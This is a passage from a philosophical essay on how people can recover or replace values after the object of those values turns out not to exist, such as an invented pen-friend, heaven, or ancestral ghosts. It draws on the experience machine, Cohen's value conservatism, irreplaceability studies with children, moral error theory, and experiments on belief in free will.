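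A second survey by Weijers gives some evidence that real people are a large part of what the machine leaves out. He asked 101 Americans to imagine that their family and friends had all entered private machines and could never be in contact with them again. The machine on offer would again supply improved versions of these people. In this survey 68% accepted, up from 42% in the first. If simulated friends were as good as real ones, losing the real ones should have made little difference. Weijers took the result to show that reality is worth much less without family. Part of the increase may have come from reduced guilt, though. Both surveys told people to ignore the effects on their families, but they may not have done so, and in the second survey entering the machine no longer meant leaving family behind.

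The result also suggests that people will accept a poor substitute when they can't have the real thing. Similarly, if the teacher had no chance of making another friend, he might reasonably ask the clerks to keep writing. This is consistent with the objection, which shows only that he would be wrong to say he had lost nothing.

Under the middle description, any two good friends are still interchangeable, which may be wrong if particular people are irreplaceable. This problem matters less for the teacher, because there was never a particular Anna to replace.

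### A middle description of the afterlife

The woman who lost her faith had expected to live on after death and meet her dead parents. She can also describe this hope in more or less detail.

| What she hoped for | What would meet it now | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| To feel that she is with her parents again | An experience machine in her last hours | Her parents, and any life afterwards |
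| That something of her will last | Her brother's memories, and work that others finish | Herself |
| That she will go on living after her body dies | Nothing, unless copying a mind becomes possible and counts as survival | Her parents |
| That she and her parents will live again together | Nothing | |

The machine is less objectionable here than in the teacher's case. Nozick did not object to limited use, and in her last hours she has little real life left to give up. She could reasonably ask for it as a comfort, though it would not reunite her with anyone.

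The hope that something of her will last is the most promising middle description, since it excludes the machine and can be fulfilled in the real world. Parfit took some comfort in connections of this kind. But she can test this description as the teacher tested his. While she still believed in heaven, she also expected her brother to remember her, and this did not make heaven any less important to her. She would have been horrified if an angel had told her that she would be remembered but would not be there, so the description leaves out the main thing she hoped for.

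If the description of what she wanted includes her being there, memories and unfinished work don't meet it, and only technology that may never exist could. Reunion is harder still, because even if someone learned to copy a living mind, her parents died without leaving a copy. So the dilemma holds for both of these hopes, although it did not hold for friendship. The teacher could drop everything peculiar to Anna and still describe something he wanted, because other people can be friends. If the woman drops whatever only an afterlife could give her, she also drops the meeting with her parents.

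She may have had other hopes for heaven that are easier to meet, such as that her parents had good lives in the end, or some assurance that their suffering mattered to somebody. She can still care about what they went through, and she can write down what she knows of it for her brother. That would serve the wish that somebody should care well, but it would not affect whether she will see them again.

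## Values that served nothing further, and things valued for their own sake

The woman who lost her faith found nothing that could fulfil her hope of meeting her dead parents. Asking what the meeting was for doesn't help her, because she may have wanted only to see them. In that case there is no further end to identify through functional recovery, and she has to decide what to do with the value itself.

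### A term that no action can change

Suppose an agent gives the existence of some object X a weight of $w$, and let $R(a)$ be everything else she values about taking an action $a$. If $P(X \mid a)$ is the probability that X exists given that she takes the action, its expected value is

$$V(a) = w\,P(X \mid a) + R(a)$$

Now suppose she is certain that there is no X and that nothing she does could bring one about. Then $P(X \mid a)$ is 0 for every action, and the difference between any two actions is

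$$V(a) - V(b) = R(a) - R(b)$$

She will make the same choices whether the weight $w$ was 6 or 6 million, as long as her other values stay the same.

The recovery procedure gives the same result. If X was the only thing she marked as valuable for its own sake, she strikes it out in the third step and has no effects to find carriers for in the fourth. In the fifth, she can only write down that nothing replaces X.

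This result relies on two assumptions, that no action changes the probability of X and that she can weigh all her values against each other on one scale. One or the other of these assumptions is false for some believers.

### Slight doubts and overriding values

Few people who stop believing something become completely certain that it is false. Suppose the woman still thinks there is a 0.001 probability that she has a soul and that prayer would save it, and suppose she values saving it at 10,000. Prayer then has an expected value of 0.001 × 10,000 = 10. If the time and awkwardness of praying subtract 4 from this, she should go on praying, although she is 99.9% sure that it does nothing.

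The slight doubt matters only because prayer would affect her soul's fate if she did have a soul. If that fate were settled whatever she did, the 10 would be added to every option and cancel out as before.

The calculation is also very fragile. Prayer is worthwhile if her credence is above 0.0004, but nobody can tell by introspection whether they believe something with probability 0.001 or 0.0001. She would also have to count other remote possibilities. If she gives a probability of 0.0008 to a God who would damn her for praying insincerely, and damnation is as bad as salvation is good, she must subtract 8, and prayer is no longer worthwhile. The problem goes away for values of ordinary size. The man who held the rite gave his ancestors' happiness a weight of 6, so a credence of 0.001 in their ghosts adds only 0.006 to the rite's value.

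The other assumption fails for a believer described in a reader's reply to Wei Dai. This believer ranks God's displeasure as worse than any amount of any other evil. Such a ranking is called *lexical* because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. The believer compares two actions by their chance of displeasing God, and considers anything else only if those chances are equal.

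Someone who puts avoiding God's displeasure before everything else rarely finds two options exactly tied. Suppose he is offered one job that pays well and another that is near his mother. If he thinks the well-paid job is a millionth more likely to lead him into sin, he takes the other, however much he needs the money. The reader's point was that such a person acts almost exactly as if his lesser concerns did not exist. When he becomes certain that there is no God, every pair of actions ties, and these concerns decide everything. He now has to weigh his mother against his salary, with no practice at doing so. Functional recovery can't tell him how, because God's displeasure never served as a way to compare them.

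If he keeps any doubt that God is unreal, however, he will go on living as a believer, because avoiding even a one-in-a-billion chance of displeasing God matters more to him than his mother and his salary. He will stop only when the last of the doubt has gone, or when he thinks every action equally likely to displease God. His reasons to pray would then end all at once, whereas the woman's would fade as her credence fell. Hardly anyone loses their faith so suddenly, which gives some support to Dai's suspicion that few people's values are really lexical.

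### Value for its own sake and value in itself

The formula treats X as something that either exists or doesn't. But people also value particular things, such as a wedding ring or a brother, and would not accept a replacement, even an identical one. Whether that makes sense depends on what a thing's final value can rest on. If it rested only on the thing's own features, anything with the same features would be equally good.

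Philosophers have often treated being valuable "in itself" and being valued "for its own sake" as the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) notes that they use both phrases to describe intrinsic value. Korsgaard's *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983) separated them. One distinction, between ends and means, concerns how people value a thing, and the other concerns whether a thing has its value in itself or gets it from some other source. Korsgaard defended Kant's view that a thing can be good as an end because people rationally choose it. A mink coat, for instance, can be somebody's end and not just her way of keeping warm, though it would have no value if nobody took any interest in it.

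Shelly Kagan's best-known example is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. An identical pen from the same shop would write just as well, but it would not have the same value. People treasure Lincoln's pen partly because it was once useful. Kagan (1998) concluded in *Rethinking intrinsic value* that we should leave open whether a thing's value for its own sake can depend partly on its relations to other things, and even on its usefulness.

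Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2000), in *A distinction in value*, gave the example of a dress that has final value for an admirer of Princess Diana because she wore it. They rejected the reply that the value belongs instead to the fact that the dress exists and was Diana's, because they thought this fact matters only on account of the dress. In their view, philosophers prefer to assign value to facts because they wrongly assume that the only proper responses to value are to prefer things and to promote them.

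This matters for the formula, which covers only preferring and promoting. It correctly implies that the woman can do nothing to bring about a meeting with her parents. But people also respond to what they value by looking after it, honouring it, missing it and mourning it, and the formula gives no way to decide whether any of those responses still makes sense.

When an object's value is relational, people can also lose their reason for treasuring it even though the object hasn't changed. Suppose a collector learns that the auction house mixed up two labels and that her dress was never Diana's. She could at least try to buy the real one. A family that has handed down its founder's cup for two centuries is worse off if a historian finds that there was no founder, since there is no real cup to look for.

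The blog post *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) agrees that people value mementos for their own sake, because they value the connection itself, but it separates this from the question of whose sake they ultimately act for. A man may polish his grandmother's cup every week for her sake, though not as a means to anything. If he learns that the cup was bought in a shop after she died, he still cares about her and can keep her letters instead. When the founder never existed, the family has lost both the memento and the person they kept it for. So in the second step of the recovery procedure, it helps to ask who or what the agent was acting for, even where the object had final value.

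### Keeping what already exists

In *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011), the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen described and began to defend a conservative bias in favour of keeping valuable things that exist, even when something more valuable could replace them. Someone who wants only to maximise value treats things as containers for it, and has no objection to destroying one to make another that holds more. Cohen's conservative accepts less value in order to keep the things that already have it.

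Cohen distinguished two attitudes that could lead someone to do this. In *particular valuing*, a person values a thing as the particular valuable thing it is, and not only for the value in it. In *personal valuing*, she values it because of its special relation to her. A visitor with no connection to an old chapel might want it to survive, while a woman who married there has a further reason. Cohen also suggested, more briefly, that people should accept some things as given and not try to shape everything to their wishes.

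Cohen's view affects the fourth step of functional recovery, finding replacements. When the man who held the rite counted remembrance as a final value, a dinner with stories scored 6 and the rite scored 5, so he should have switched. If the rite is a valuable thing that already exists, Cohen's conservative may keep it anyway, as long as the bias is strong enough to outweigh a difference of 1. Cohen would not say how strong it should be, so the man has a reason to keep the rite but can't tell whether it is enough. In *The Truth in Conservatism*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, Harry (2007) quotes Cohen asking readers not to expect him to weigh this truth against others that may conflict with it. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* likewise describes the bias as non-absolute.

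Cohen's bias favours only valuable things that exist. The ancestors' ghosts do not exist, so the bias gives the man no reason to go on trying to please them. It supports keeping only what has grown up around the belief in them, such as the songs, the recipes and the yearly meeting.

Even for those, history may allow more change than people expect. In *Engaging with the Past*, Matthes questions the common assumption that whatever we value for its history is irreplaceable and has to be preserved. One of his examples is the tea ceremony. It can't be stored like an object, and each performance is a new one. The rite is similar, so the man might leave out the incense this year and still perform the same rite.

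### Whether this is only status quo bias

An obvious objection to Cohen is that, as *Against Conservatism About Value* argues, conservatism about value is just status quo bias in the form of a theory. If bias is enough to explain the view's appeal, that appeal is poor evidence that the view is true.

A standard way to look for such a bias is to reverse the choice, as De Brigard did with the experience machine. Suppose the man's family had always held dinners with stories and someone proposed the rite instead. Anyone who favours the rite on its merits should now want to switch to it. Cohen's conservative would keep the dinners. This is consistent, since he never claimed that the rite was better, only that it matters which one the family already has.

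Nebel replies in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* that status quo bias can be fully rational. His opening example is New Coke, the sweeter drink that replaced Coca-Cola's classic formula in 1985. He argues that subjective theories of rational preference, which appeal only to a person's own attitudes, give no plausible grounds for calling someone irrational for preferring what she already has. On one kind of objective theory, we should have a conservative bias toward existing things of value. Nebel argues that this view explains some convincing parts of common-sense morality and may justify status quo bias.

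A simple test of coherence favours Cohen. A person who always prefers whichever of two things she has will refuse to swap in either direction, so nobody can take her money through a cycle of trades. Her bias can still leave her worse off. Suppose she won't give up a valuable thing for a gain of less than 1, and she has ten chances in a row to replace her current house with one that is better by 0.9. She refuses each time and ends up 9 worse off than she could have been, although she would have accepted the tenth house if it had been offered first. Cohen could answer that replacing ten houses destroys ten valuable things, so it is reasonable to count the loss each time. How convincing this is depends on whether she would feel all ten losses or only the loss of her original house.

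Others have tried to keep Cohen's judgements without the status quo bias. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that someone who wants the best outcome can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as a source of final value. If the rite's two hundred years are worth 2 points, it scores 7 and beats the dinner with stories. But then a neighbouring family's older rite, worth 3 points for its history, would score 8, and the man should drop his own rite and join theirs, whereas Cohen's conservative could keep his own. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) instead proposes that certain features of a thing directly warrant keeping it, so there is no need to defend status quo bias.

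Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, starts from psychology instead. People become attached to valuable things that are part of their lives, and also to things of fairly neutral value. Breaking an attachment hurts, which is a reason to favour things people are attached to over things nobody is attached to. This makes sense of the man's feelings about the rite. It also means that the pain of losing something is weak evidence of its value, since people can badly miss worthless things.

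### A duplicate of someone you love

The case that some things are irreplaceable is strongest for people. Suppose a man's wife dies and, by chance, an exact duplicate of her appears in her place. The duplicate is just as kind and funny, and she seems to remember their wedding. Parfit's Relation R doesn't hold between the two women, because the wife's mental states didn't cause the duplicate's. If the man loved his wife for her qualities, he seems to have lost nothing, and he should also have been ready to exchange her for anyone a little kinder and funnier.

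Most people find both conclusions absurd, but philosophers disagree about why. David Velleman, in *Love as a Moral Emotion* (1999), uses Kant's distinction between price and dignity. Anything with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, but a person has dignity, and the right response to dignity is to appreciate that person without comparing them with anyone else. The duplicate is a person too, so the man might well come to love her, but she can't make up for his wife's death.

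Niko Kolodny argues in *Love as Valuing a Relationship* (2003) that a person's reasons for loving someone lie in their relationship. The man has twenty years of marriage with his wife and none with the duplicate, even if she seems to remember them. Christopher Grau's *Irreplaceability and Unique Value* (2004) connects the question to Diana's dress. He uses the term *unique value* for the value of a thing that nothing could replace, even in theory, and argues that it is a kind of final value that depends on facts outside the thing itself.

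These accounts differ over what would happen next. Suppose the man doesn't find out about the exchange for ten years. On Kolodny's account, he now has a ten-year relationship with the duplicate, which gives him reasons to love her, and he also has his original wife to mourn. That seems right. Someone who thought only qualities mattered would say that nothing important had happened.

Part of the reluctance to accept duplicates may come from a factual belief rather than a view about value. In an experiment with 5- and 6-year-olds, a machine appeared to copy a live hamster. Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom report in *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?* that the children thought the copy had more of the hamster's physical features than of its memories. According to Scientific American, most children thought the copy had the original's broken tooth, but about half thought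 it would not share the original's memories. When the experimenters introduced the hamster by name, as Dax, the proportion who doubted that its mental traits had been copied rose to about 70%. A person who refuses a duplicate spouse may similarly be imagining someone who looks the same but has a different mind, even though the story rules this out.

### Children and the copying machine

Toys and blankets avoid that complication because they have no memories to lose. Hood and Bloom (2008), in *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates*, tested whether young children care about a particular object itself or only about its properties. The researchers used a conjurer's cabinet that looked like a scientific machine. An experimenter put an object in one of its two boxes, and a hidden accomplice put a matching object in the other, so the machine seemed to have copied the first.

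Lehrer reports in *How Your iPhone and Your Rolex Are Like Blankies* that there were 43 children, aged three to six. They first watched the machine copy a block and a rubber animal. When it copied a stretchy toy man that belonged to the experimenters, 62% chose the copy over the original, so most of them did not distrust copies in general.

Some of the children had brought an attachment object, such as the blanket or soft toy they slept with every night, and the others had brought a favourite toy. Allan (2017) reports in *The Comfort of Childhood Toys and Attachment* that four of the 22 attached children wouldn't let the machine copy their object. Of the 18 who agreed, 13 refused the copy and wanted the original back. In total, 17 of the 22 (77%) refused either the copying or the copy. The children who had brought a favourite toy were more willing to accept a replacement.

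Some of the remaining five may not have been content either. Nathalia Gjersoe, who helped run the studies, said that children most often reacted with horror to the idea of taking the copy home. In Jarrett (2013), *The psychology of stuff and things*, she recalls "a few very sweet and obedient children" who agreed and then burst into tears.

The comparison with favourite toys helps to rule out ownership as the explanation. Children come to put extra value on whatever belongs to them, but the favourite toys belonged to them too. Attached children might still be more anxious than others, and the researchers couldn't randomly assign children to be attached to something. A second study avoided this problem by using objects that none of the children owned. The experimenters told six-year-olds that a metal goblet was special, either because it was silver or because it had belonged to the Queen.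 According to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, the children thought a copy of the silver goblet was worth as much as the original, but valued the royal goblet above any copy. It seems they could already distinguish an object's history from the features that a copy can share.

Hood and Bloom compare the children's reasoning to the adult idea that objects contain an invisible essence, which people treat as physically real. If they are right, a child who refuses a copy of her blanket is making the same kind of mistake as the woman who believed in souls, because a blanket has no essence. One could conclude that the child should take the copy once she learns this.

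But the blanket's history is real, since it was in her cot every night and the copy wasn't. A person who stops believing in the essence can therefore still prefer the original because of its history, much as the woman kept her concern for her brother after she stopped believing in the soul. Adults seem to do this. Allan says that she doesn't attribute any life force to the stuffed puffin she was given at two, yet she still finds him comforting and often sleeps with him when she visits her parents. She also cites an experiment in which adults showed more unconscious stress when they cut up pictures of their own attachment objects than pictures of an unfamiliar teddy bear.

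People vary in how much they care about such histories. Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues (2014), in *Individualism and the Extended-Self*, found that Americans valued authentic objects connected with a particular person, such as a sweater or a work of art, more than Indians did. The two groups put the same value on a genuine dinosaur bone or moon rock. So anyone attempting functional recovery has to ask a given person whether she treats relics and mementos as irreplaceable, rather than assume that she does.

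### Grief for someone who never lived

The retired teacher, like the man in the duplicate story, had a particular person in mind, but Anna never existed. What he has lost depends on what love responds to. If he loved her for her courage and humour, his love could move to someone else who has those qualities. On Velleman's account, there was no person to appreciate. On Kolodny's, there was no relationship with her, only an exchange with three clerks, so he was mistaken about his reasons for love as well as about her. Neither account leaves him anything to transfer. If there is some truth in the idea that a loved person is irreplaceable, it applies to Anna too, in the sense that he would not have accepted another lighthouse keeper's daughter in her place.

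The teacher will probably grieve, and it isn't obvious that he should. Grief usually responds to the loss of something that existed. Jarrett quotes a woman who compared the fire that took her home to "a form of death", but her home had existed. Nobody has died here, and if the teacher pictures Anna alone in her lighthouse and pities her, his pity rests on a mistake. Still, he had expected more letters and perhaps a visit to the coast, and he can reasonably be sad that none of it will happen and that the friend he thought he had for ten years never existed.

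The formula helps to show why this is not confused. The term for X is the same whatever he does, but it does vary with how the world might have been. The man who stopped believing in the ancestors once thought that holding the rite brought about an outcome worth 11, and he now thinks the outcome is worth 5 at most. Nothing he does will recover the 6 that went with the ancestors' happiness, but his view of how well things are going has changed by that amount, so it would be odd if he felt nothing.

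The woman's grief is different again. Her parents were real, so objections about imaginary people don't apply to it. While she believed in heaven, she thought of their deaths as a long separation. Now she has to accept that their lives ended, and she may be mourning them properly for the first time.

### Changed conduct towards the past

Losing the object can also change what a person owes. The woman felt guilty for years about mornings when she didn't pray, because she thought she had harmed her soul. She can let go of that guilt, since there was no soul to harm, but her guilt about being short with her brother should stay. Much of the discomfort of an ontological crisis may come from a mix of both kinds of guilt, and separating them is useful even though it recovers nothing.

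New debts can also appear. If the teacher turned down his neighbour's invitations so that he could stay at home and write to Anna, he gave up time with a real person for an imaginary one. This was a reasonable choice between two friends at the time, but now he may want to apologise, or at least accept the next invitation.

Promises are harder. Suppose the man swore to the ghost of his great-grandfather that he would never sell the family's field. He can't wrong a ghost that doesn't exist, so the oath itself no longer binds him. If his sister heard it and built her house next to the field because of it, though, he has a reason to keep his word that has nothing to do with ghosts. (He may also owe something to his real great-grandfather, if he thinks the living can have duties to the dead.)

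The teacher must also decide what to do with the letters. They are not what he took them to be, just as the collector's dress was not Diana's. But he read them in the winter after he retired, when little else gave him pleasure, and he might keep them because of that. He would then value the same paper because of a different relation, which is sensible if the relation is real and matters to him. He shouldn't invent one to avoid throwing them away.

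### Two ways of letting go

"Letting go" can mean that a person stops grieving for X and planning around it, or that she stops valuing X altogether. Under the formula, both lead to the same choices, because a constant term cancels out and so has the same effect as a missing one. The difference matters if the probability of X ever changes.

Suppose that in thirty years somebody learns to copy a living mind, and the woman becomes convinced that a copy would let her survive. If she still valued living on after her body's death and had only stopped hoping for it, she would seriously consider being copied. If she had trained herself not to want it, she would turn down something she once wanted more than anything. This is a reason to keep the value and give up only the hope, at least where new evidence or technology might bring the object back. Nothing could make it true that Anna wrote those letters,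 so the teacher has less reason to keep wanting it to be true.

Keeping a value that can't be satisfied also has a downside that the formula leaves out. Someone may spend years longing for a heaven she is sure doesn't exist. If the longing makes the rest of her life worse, her other values, the ones in $R$, give her a reason to weaken it. She wouldn't have to pretend that it had been foolish.

### Whether a new end preserves the old one

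People who have lost something they lived for often take up something else. Suppose the teacher joins a group that restores old lighthouses. By his present values, the work is worth 2 to him in exercise and conversation, but it takes up evenings worth 3, so he loses 1 by joining. After a year he might come to love the lighthouses for their own sake, and then the work would be worth another 5, for a net gain of 4.

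Those 5 points don't preserve any of the value he placed on Anna. He wanted a particular woman to be happy, and a sound roof on a lighthouse does nothing for her. The new end resembles the old one in its subject, and it may attract him for that reason, but that doesn't make it the same value, any more than a shared name would if the group had a member called Anna. He also can't use the 5 points to justify joining, because he would be judging the choice by values he doesn't have yet. Judging that way would also justify taking a pill that made him love counting bricks.

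He might answer that he already wants something to care about, and that having it is worth more than 1 to him. Then joining makes sense by his present values. But then caring about Anna served a further end after all, and he has found a carrier for that end by ordinary functional recovery. His wish for her to be happy still has no carrier, so the fifth step should record that wish even if he is glad he joined.

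Something similar happened to a girl called Laurel, whose case the University of Bristol describes alongside Hood and Bloom's results. She lost a toy called Mouse in a park, and her mother put up a poster asking for its return. Nobody found it, but someone who had seen a photograph knitted her a copy. Laurel noticed the difference and was delighted with the new toy anyway, though she never became attached to it in the same way. The teacher might feel much the same about the lighthouse. Over time he could come to love it more than he loved Anna, but this would be a second love rather than a recovery of the first.

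## Jobs that only belief in the object could do

The retired teacher enjoyed his letters because he thought a friend, Anna, had written them. Anna did not exist, but his belief in her cheered him up. The letters stopped having that effect when he learned that clerks had written them.

The woman who lost her faith had relied on beliefs in the same way. Even if there is no hell or heaven, the fear of hell often stopped her from lying, and expecting to see her parents again in heaven comforted her at their funerals.

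To tell the two kinds of job apart, one can imagine the object without the belief, and then the belief without the object.

| Job | Would it get done if the object existed but nobody believed in it? | Would it get done if people believed in it but it did not exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestors sending rain | Yes | No |
| Heaven reuniting her with her parents | Yes | No |
| Hell deterring lies | No | Yes |
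| Heaven comforting the bereaved | No | Yes |

The jobs that belief did have one advantage for functional recovery, because they actually got done. The ancestors' ghosts never watered a field, whereas fear of hell has probably kept many people from falsifying their accounts. But the agent now thinks the belief that did these jobs is false, so she can't simply go on using it.

A scarecrow works only while crows take it for a man. When they stop being fooled, the farmer can put up a net, which works whatever crows believe. The woman who has lost her fear of hell could use a similar replacement. Most of her remaining reasons for not lying depend on somebody finding out, and the fear was most useful when nobody could. She might ask a colleague to check her expenses every month, which would leave fewer lies that nobody could discover. The checks would do part of what the fear did without requiring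 her to believe in hell, but she will ask for them only if she wants to be honest. A man who kept his accounts straight purely out of fear has no reason to replace the fear once it has gone, even though his customers would like him to.

She was comforted by the thought that she would see her parents again. Her brother's company or a sedative might make her feel better, but neither would give her that thought. Only the old belief could, and to get it back she would have to persuade herself of something she has good reason to think untrue. When a job depends in this way on the content of a false belief, no honest replacement can do it.

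### What to do with moral talk if there are no moral facts

Philosophers have worked through the choices in a closely related case. Moral error theorists think there are no moral facts and that judgements such as "lying is wrong" are therefore never true. If they are right, belief in moral facts has done all the good that people credit to morality itself. John Burgess asked in 1998 how people should change their practices after discovering such an error, and Kalf (2023) calls this the "now what question".

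In Lutz (2014), *The 'Now What' Problem for Error Theory*, a philosopher called Errol has just finished a dissertation defending error theory. His friend Rachel, who is watching a news report about a serial killer, asks him if he agrees that it's awful. Errol can't appeal to a moral duty to decide how to answer. He can only ask which policy would best serve aims he shares with nearly everyone, such as believing what is true, keeping his friends and not becoming a murderer.

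Errol could give up moral talk and thought, as Hinckfuss and Richard Garner recommend. Scientists did this with phlogiston when they found it didn't exist. Abolition keeps Errol truthful, and its supporters don't try to preserve the other jobs that moral belief did. Garner thinks one of these was to encourage wars and other conflicts. The strongest objection is that moral belief also protects people from their own bad reasoning. Murder is rarely in the murderer's long-term interest, but someone who has to work this out each time may get it wrong. A person who believes that murder is wrong doesn't start the calculation. Errol also hates murder, so he has his own reasons to want that protection. Lutz doubts that people could give up moral thinking, since they learn it so young.

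Jonas Olson thinks Errol should keep his moral beliefs. In everyday life Errol should go on believing that killing is wrong, and he should attend to his belief in error theory only in places like the seminar room. This promises to preserve every job his moral beliefs did, because he still has those beliefs. Olson thinks people already divide their beliefs this way. For example, someone who knows that a politician is a liar may still believe her during a rousing speech. Lutz replies that this listener changes his mind and then changes it back, and that believing something while also disbelieving it is irrational, if it is possible at all.

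The division is especially unlikely to work for belief in hell. The woman would need to believe in hell when she was alone and tempted to lie, which is when she would be glad to remember that it doesn't exist.

Richard Joyce recommends treating morality as a useful fiction. People can say that Sherlock Holmes lived on Baker Street, and even tour London looking for the scenes of his cases, without believing that he existed. In the same way, someone who doesn't believe in moral facts could think of stealing as wrong while knowing that this is a story. Joyce claims that playing along with the story would still make them less likely to steal. Lutz answers with a dilemma. If the story makes no difference to what they do, it has lost its main benefit. If it stops them from stealing when they otherwise would, they are acting on a fiction, like a theatregoer who runs on stage to save the princess.

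I think the dilemma is too quick.

A runner who pretends that a dog is chasing her can run faster without being deceived, because she already wants to run fast. A fiction can help Errol in the same way when he is tempted to do something he would regret, but it can only strengthen a motive he already has. Fiction helps even less with the woman's grief. She might feel better after talking to a photograph of her parents, but a story she knows is made up gives her no reason to expect to see them again.

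The last option, which Lutz calls substitutionism, is to replace moral beliefs with others that serve similar purposes. He compares moral concepts with the concept of God. If there were an all-powerful, perfectly good creator who never gave Moses the Ten Commandments, people would say that God exists and that they had been wrong about Moses. If the creator were not good, they would say that it wasn't God, because goodness is essential to the concept. Lutz thinks morality lacks one of its essential features, perhaps its authority over people regardless of what they want. He suggests finding something that has as many of the other features as possible and using moral words for that. For example, Errol could replace the belief that murder is wrong with the belief that he disapproves of murder. When he tells Rachel that the killer is awful, she learns what she mostly wanted to know, that he is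 as appalled as she is. Sebastian Köhler and Michael Ridge proposed a related reform in which moral words would express attitudes like disapproval instead of reporting them.

Errol's new belief is true, and it can move him to act because it concerns something he cares about. Lutz admits that it will mislead Rachel somewhat, since she will think he means what she means. Jaquet (2020), *Sorting Out Solutions to the Now-What Problem*, raises a deeper objection, that replacing moral judgements with attitudes or with beliefs about non-moral facts is only a form of abolition. This is partly a dispute about labels, because Lutz reserves the word "abolitionism" for people who throw out every norm that others hold on moral grounds. But it also matters in practice, because the belief that stealing is wrong applies to Errol even on a day when he doesn't mind stealing, while the belief that he disapproves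 of stealing may be false that day.

Substitution is the closest of the four to functional recovery, and it suits the woman's honesty fairly well. She can replace "God will punish me for lying" with "my brother relies on what I tell him", which is true whether or not she feels like being honest. Substitution can't replace her belief that she will see her parents, for the reason already given.

### People who leave religion

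Many people expect the loss of such beliefs to change how others behave. Religion News Service cites a 2019 survey in which 44% of Americans and 45% of people across 34 countries said that belief in God is necessary to be moral and have good values.

*Religious residue* (Van Tongeren and colleagues, 2021) compared people who are religious, people who used to be and people who never were, in three studies with nationally representative samples from the United States, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Hong Kong. The formerly religious still resembled believers in ways that included their moral attitudes, values and consumer behaviour. The John Templeton Foundation's *Here's How Religion Imprints Us Even When We Walk Away* places them in a "psychological middle ground" between believers and people who never believed. Formerly religious people also tended to keep volunteering after they left.

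These results count against the idea that people's conduct collapses when they lose their belief, but they don't show what now sustains that conduct in place of belief. The former believers may have found new reasons to volunteer, or may be carrying on out of habit. If it is habit, their resemblance to believers should fade over the years, but it should last if they have found new reasons. People who leave a religion may also have been less devout than those who stay, and so have stood between the two groups even before they left.

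BPS raises another possibility, that being a volunteer can become part of anyone's identity, religious or not. This would be an example of what Allport called functional autonomy. The volunteers would then need no replacement for their faith, because they would have come to value the work itself.

Some of what remains may be the old belief. *To Hell With the Devil* (Van Tongeren, Brady and colleagues, 2024) examines negative religious beliefs that linger among people who have left religion. If the woman still half-expects to be punished when she tells a lie, her fear is still doing its old job, and she would probably prefer to be without it.

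### A congregation without a god

The Sunday Assembly, which began in London in 2013, holds services for people who don't believe in the supernatural. They sing pop songs together, listen to a talk, have a moment of reflection and pass round a collection plate. The Assembly also has smaller groups for crafts, reading or voluntary work.

Researchers at Brunel University London surveyed 92 people who had attended the community's events, monthly for six months in 2015. Members who spent more time in the small groups later reported higher wellbeing. Ten extra hours a month was associated with a rise of about 0.3 on a ten-point scale, equivalent to moving from the 59th to the 69th percentile of the sample. Attending the Sunday services made no measurable difference, and neither did time spent in other organisations. When members said what made them feel part of the community, they most often mentioned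 chatting before and after the service or helping to run it.

The role seems to have been refilled, but the evidence is limited. The Brunel study did not randomly assign members to groups, only 51 people completed all six questionnaires, and there was no religious congregation for comparison. The effect appeared among the 39 men but not the 53 women, which the researchers had not predicted, and the small groups didn't reduce loneliness. *Do You Need Religion to Enjoy the Benefits of Church Services?* does compare secular congregations with mainstream and conservative religious ones. In that survey, people who felt more connected to their congregation reported a better quality of life. As in the Brunel study, causation may run in either direction.

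Even if the Sunday Assembly does make its members happier, people never needed belief to find company. Churches provided company by bringing people together every week, and belief was one reason they came. The woman could find friends at the Assembly, but the study didn't test whether its services could comfort her about her parents or keep her honest.

### Experiments on belief in free will

Researchers can't randomly assign people to lose their religion, but they can try to weaken a belief for an hour. Psychologists have tried this most often with belief in free will. Some philosophers fear that people would behave worse if they stopped believing in free will, and that could be true even if free will doesn't exist.

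*The Value of Believing in Free Will* (Vohs and Schooler, 2008) reports two experiments. In the first, 30 students read one of two passages by the biologist Francis Crick, one that called free will an illusion and one that didn't mention it. They then did 20 sums on a computer. The experimenter told them that a fault would make it display each answer unless they pressed the space bar. Students who had read the passage against free will let the answer appear 14.0 times on average, compared with 9.7 times in the other group.

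Letting an answer appear might be laziness rather than dishonesty, so the second experiment, with 122 students, tested active cheating. Some students spent a minute on each of 15 statements, which supported free will, supported determinism or covered neutral subjects such as sugar beet. They then took a test, marked it themselves, shredded their answers and paid themselves a dollar for each one they had got right. Students who had read the determinist statements took more money than any other group, including two groups whose tests the experimenter marked.

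The second result is weaker than it looks. Because the students shredded their answers, Vohs and Schooler knew only the total each session's group of two to five people had taken. They gave every member the group's average and analysed the members as separate observations, so one greedy student could count as several. Vohs and Schooler have also released a version of the paper with corrected statistics for this experiment.

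Other researchers struggled to repeat the findings. *Many Labs 5* cites a 2015 replication by Embley, Johnson and Giner-Sorolla in which arguments against free will had no effect on cheating. In *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?* (2020), Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues report five studies with 162 to 982 participants and describe their attempts as largely unsuccessful. They found it hard even to change people's beliefs reliably.

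*Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2022) combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. It measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. The texts, statements and videos weakened belief in free will by only 0.29. The paper also measured their effects on what people went on to do.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average effect (g) | Effect after correction for small-study bias |
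|---|---|---|---|
| Antisocial behaviour | 23 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Cheating | 8 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Conformity | 6 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Punishing others | 9 | −0.15 | 0.00 |

The correction is needed because small studies tend to get published only when they find large effects. Here, the small studies found effects and the larger ones mostly didn't. Genschow and colleagues warn that there were too few experiments on cheating, conformity and punishment for the corrected figures to be reliable. They conclude that there is no good evidence of any effect on behaviour, which doesn't show that there is none.

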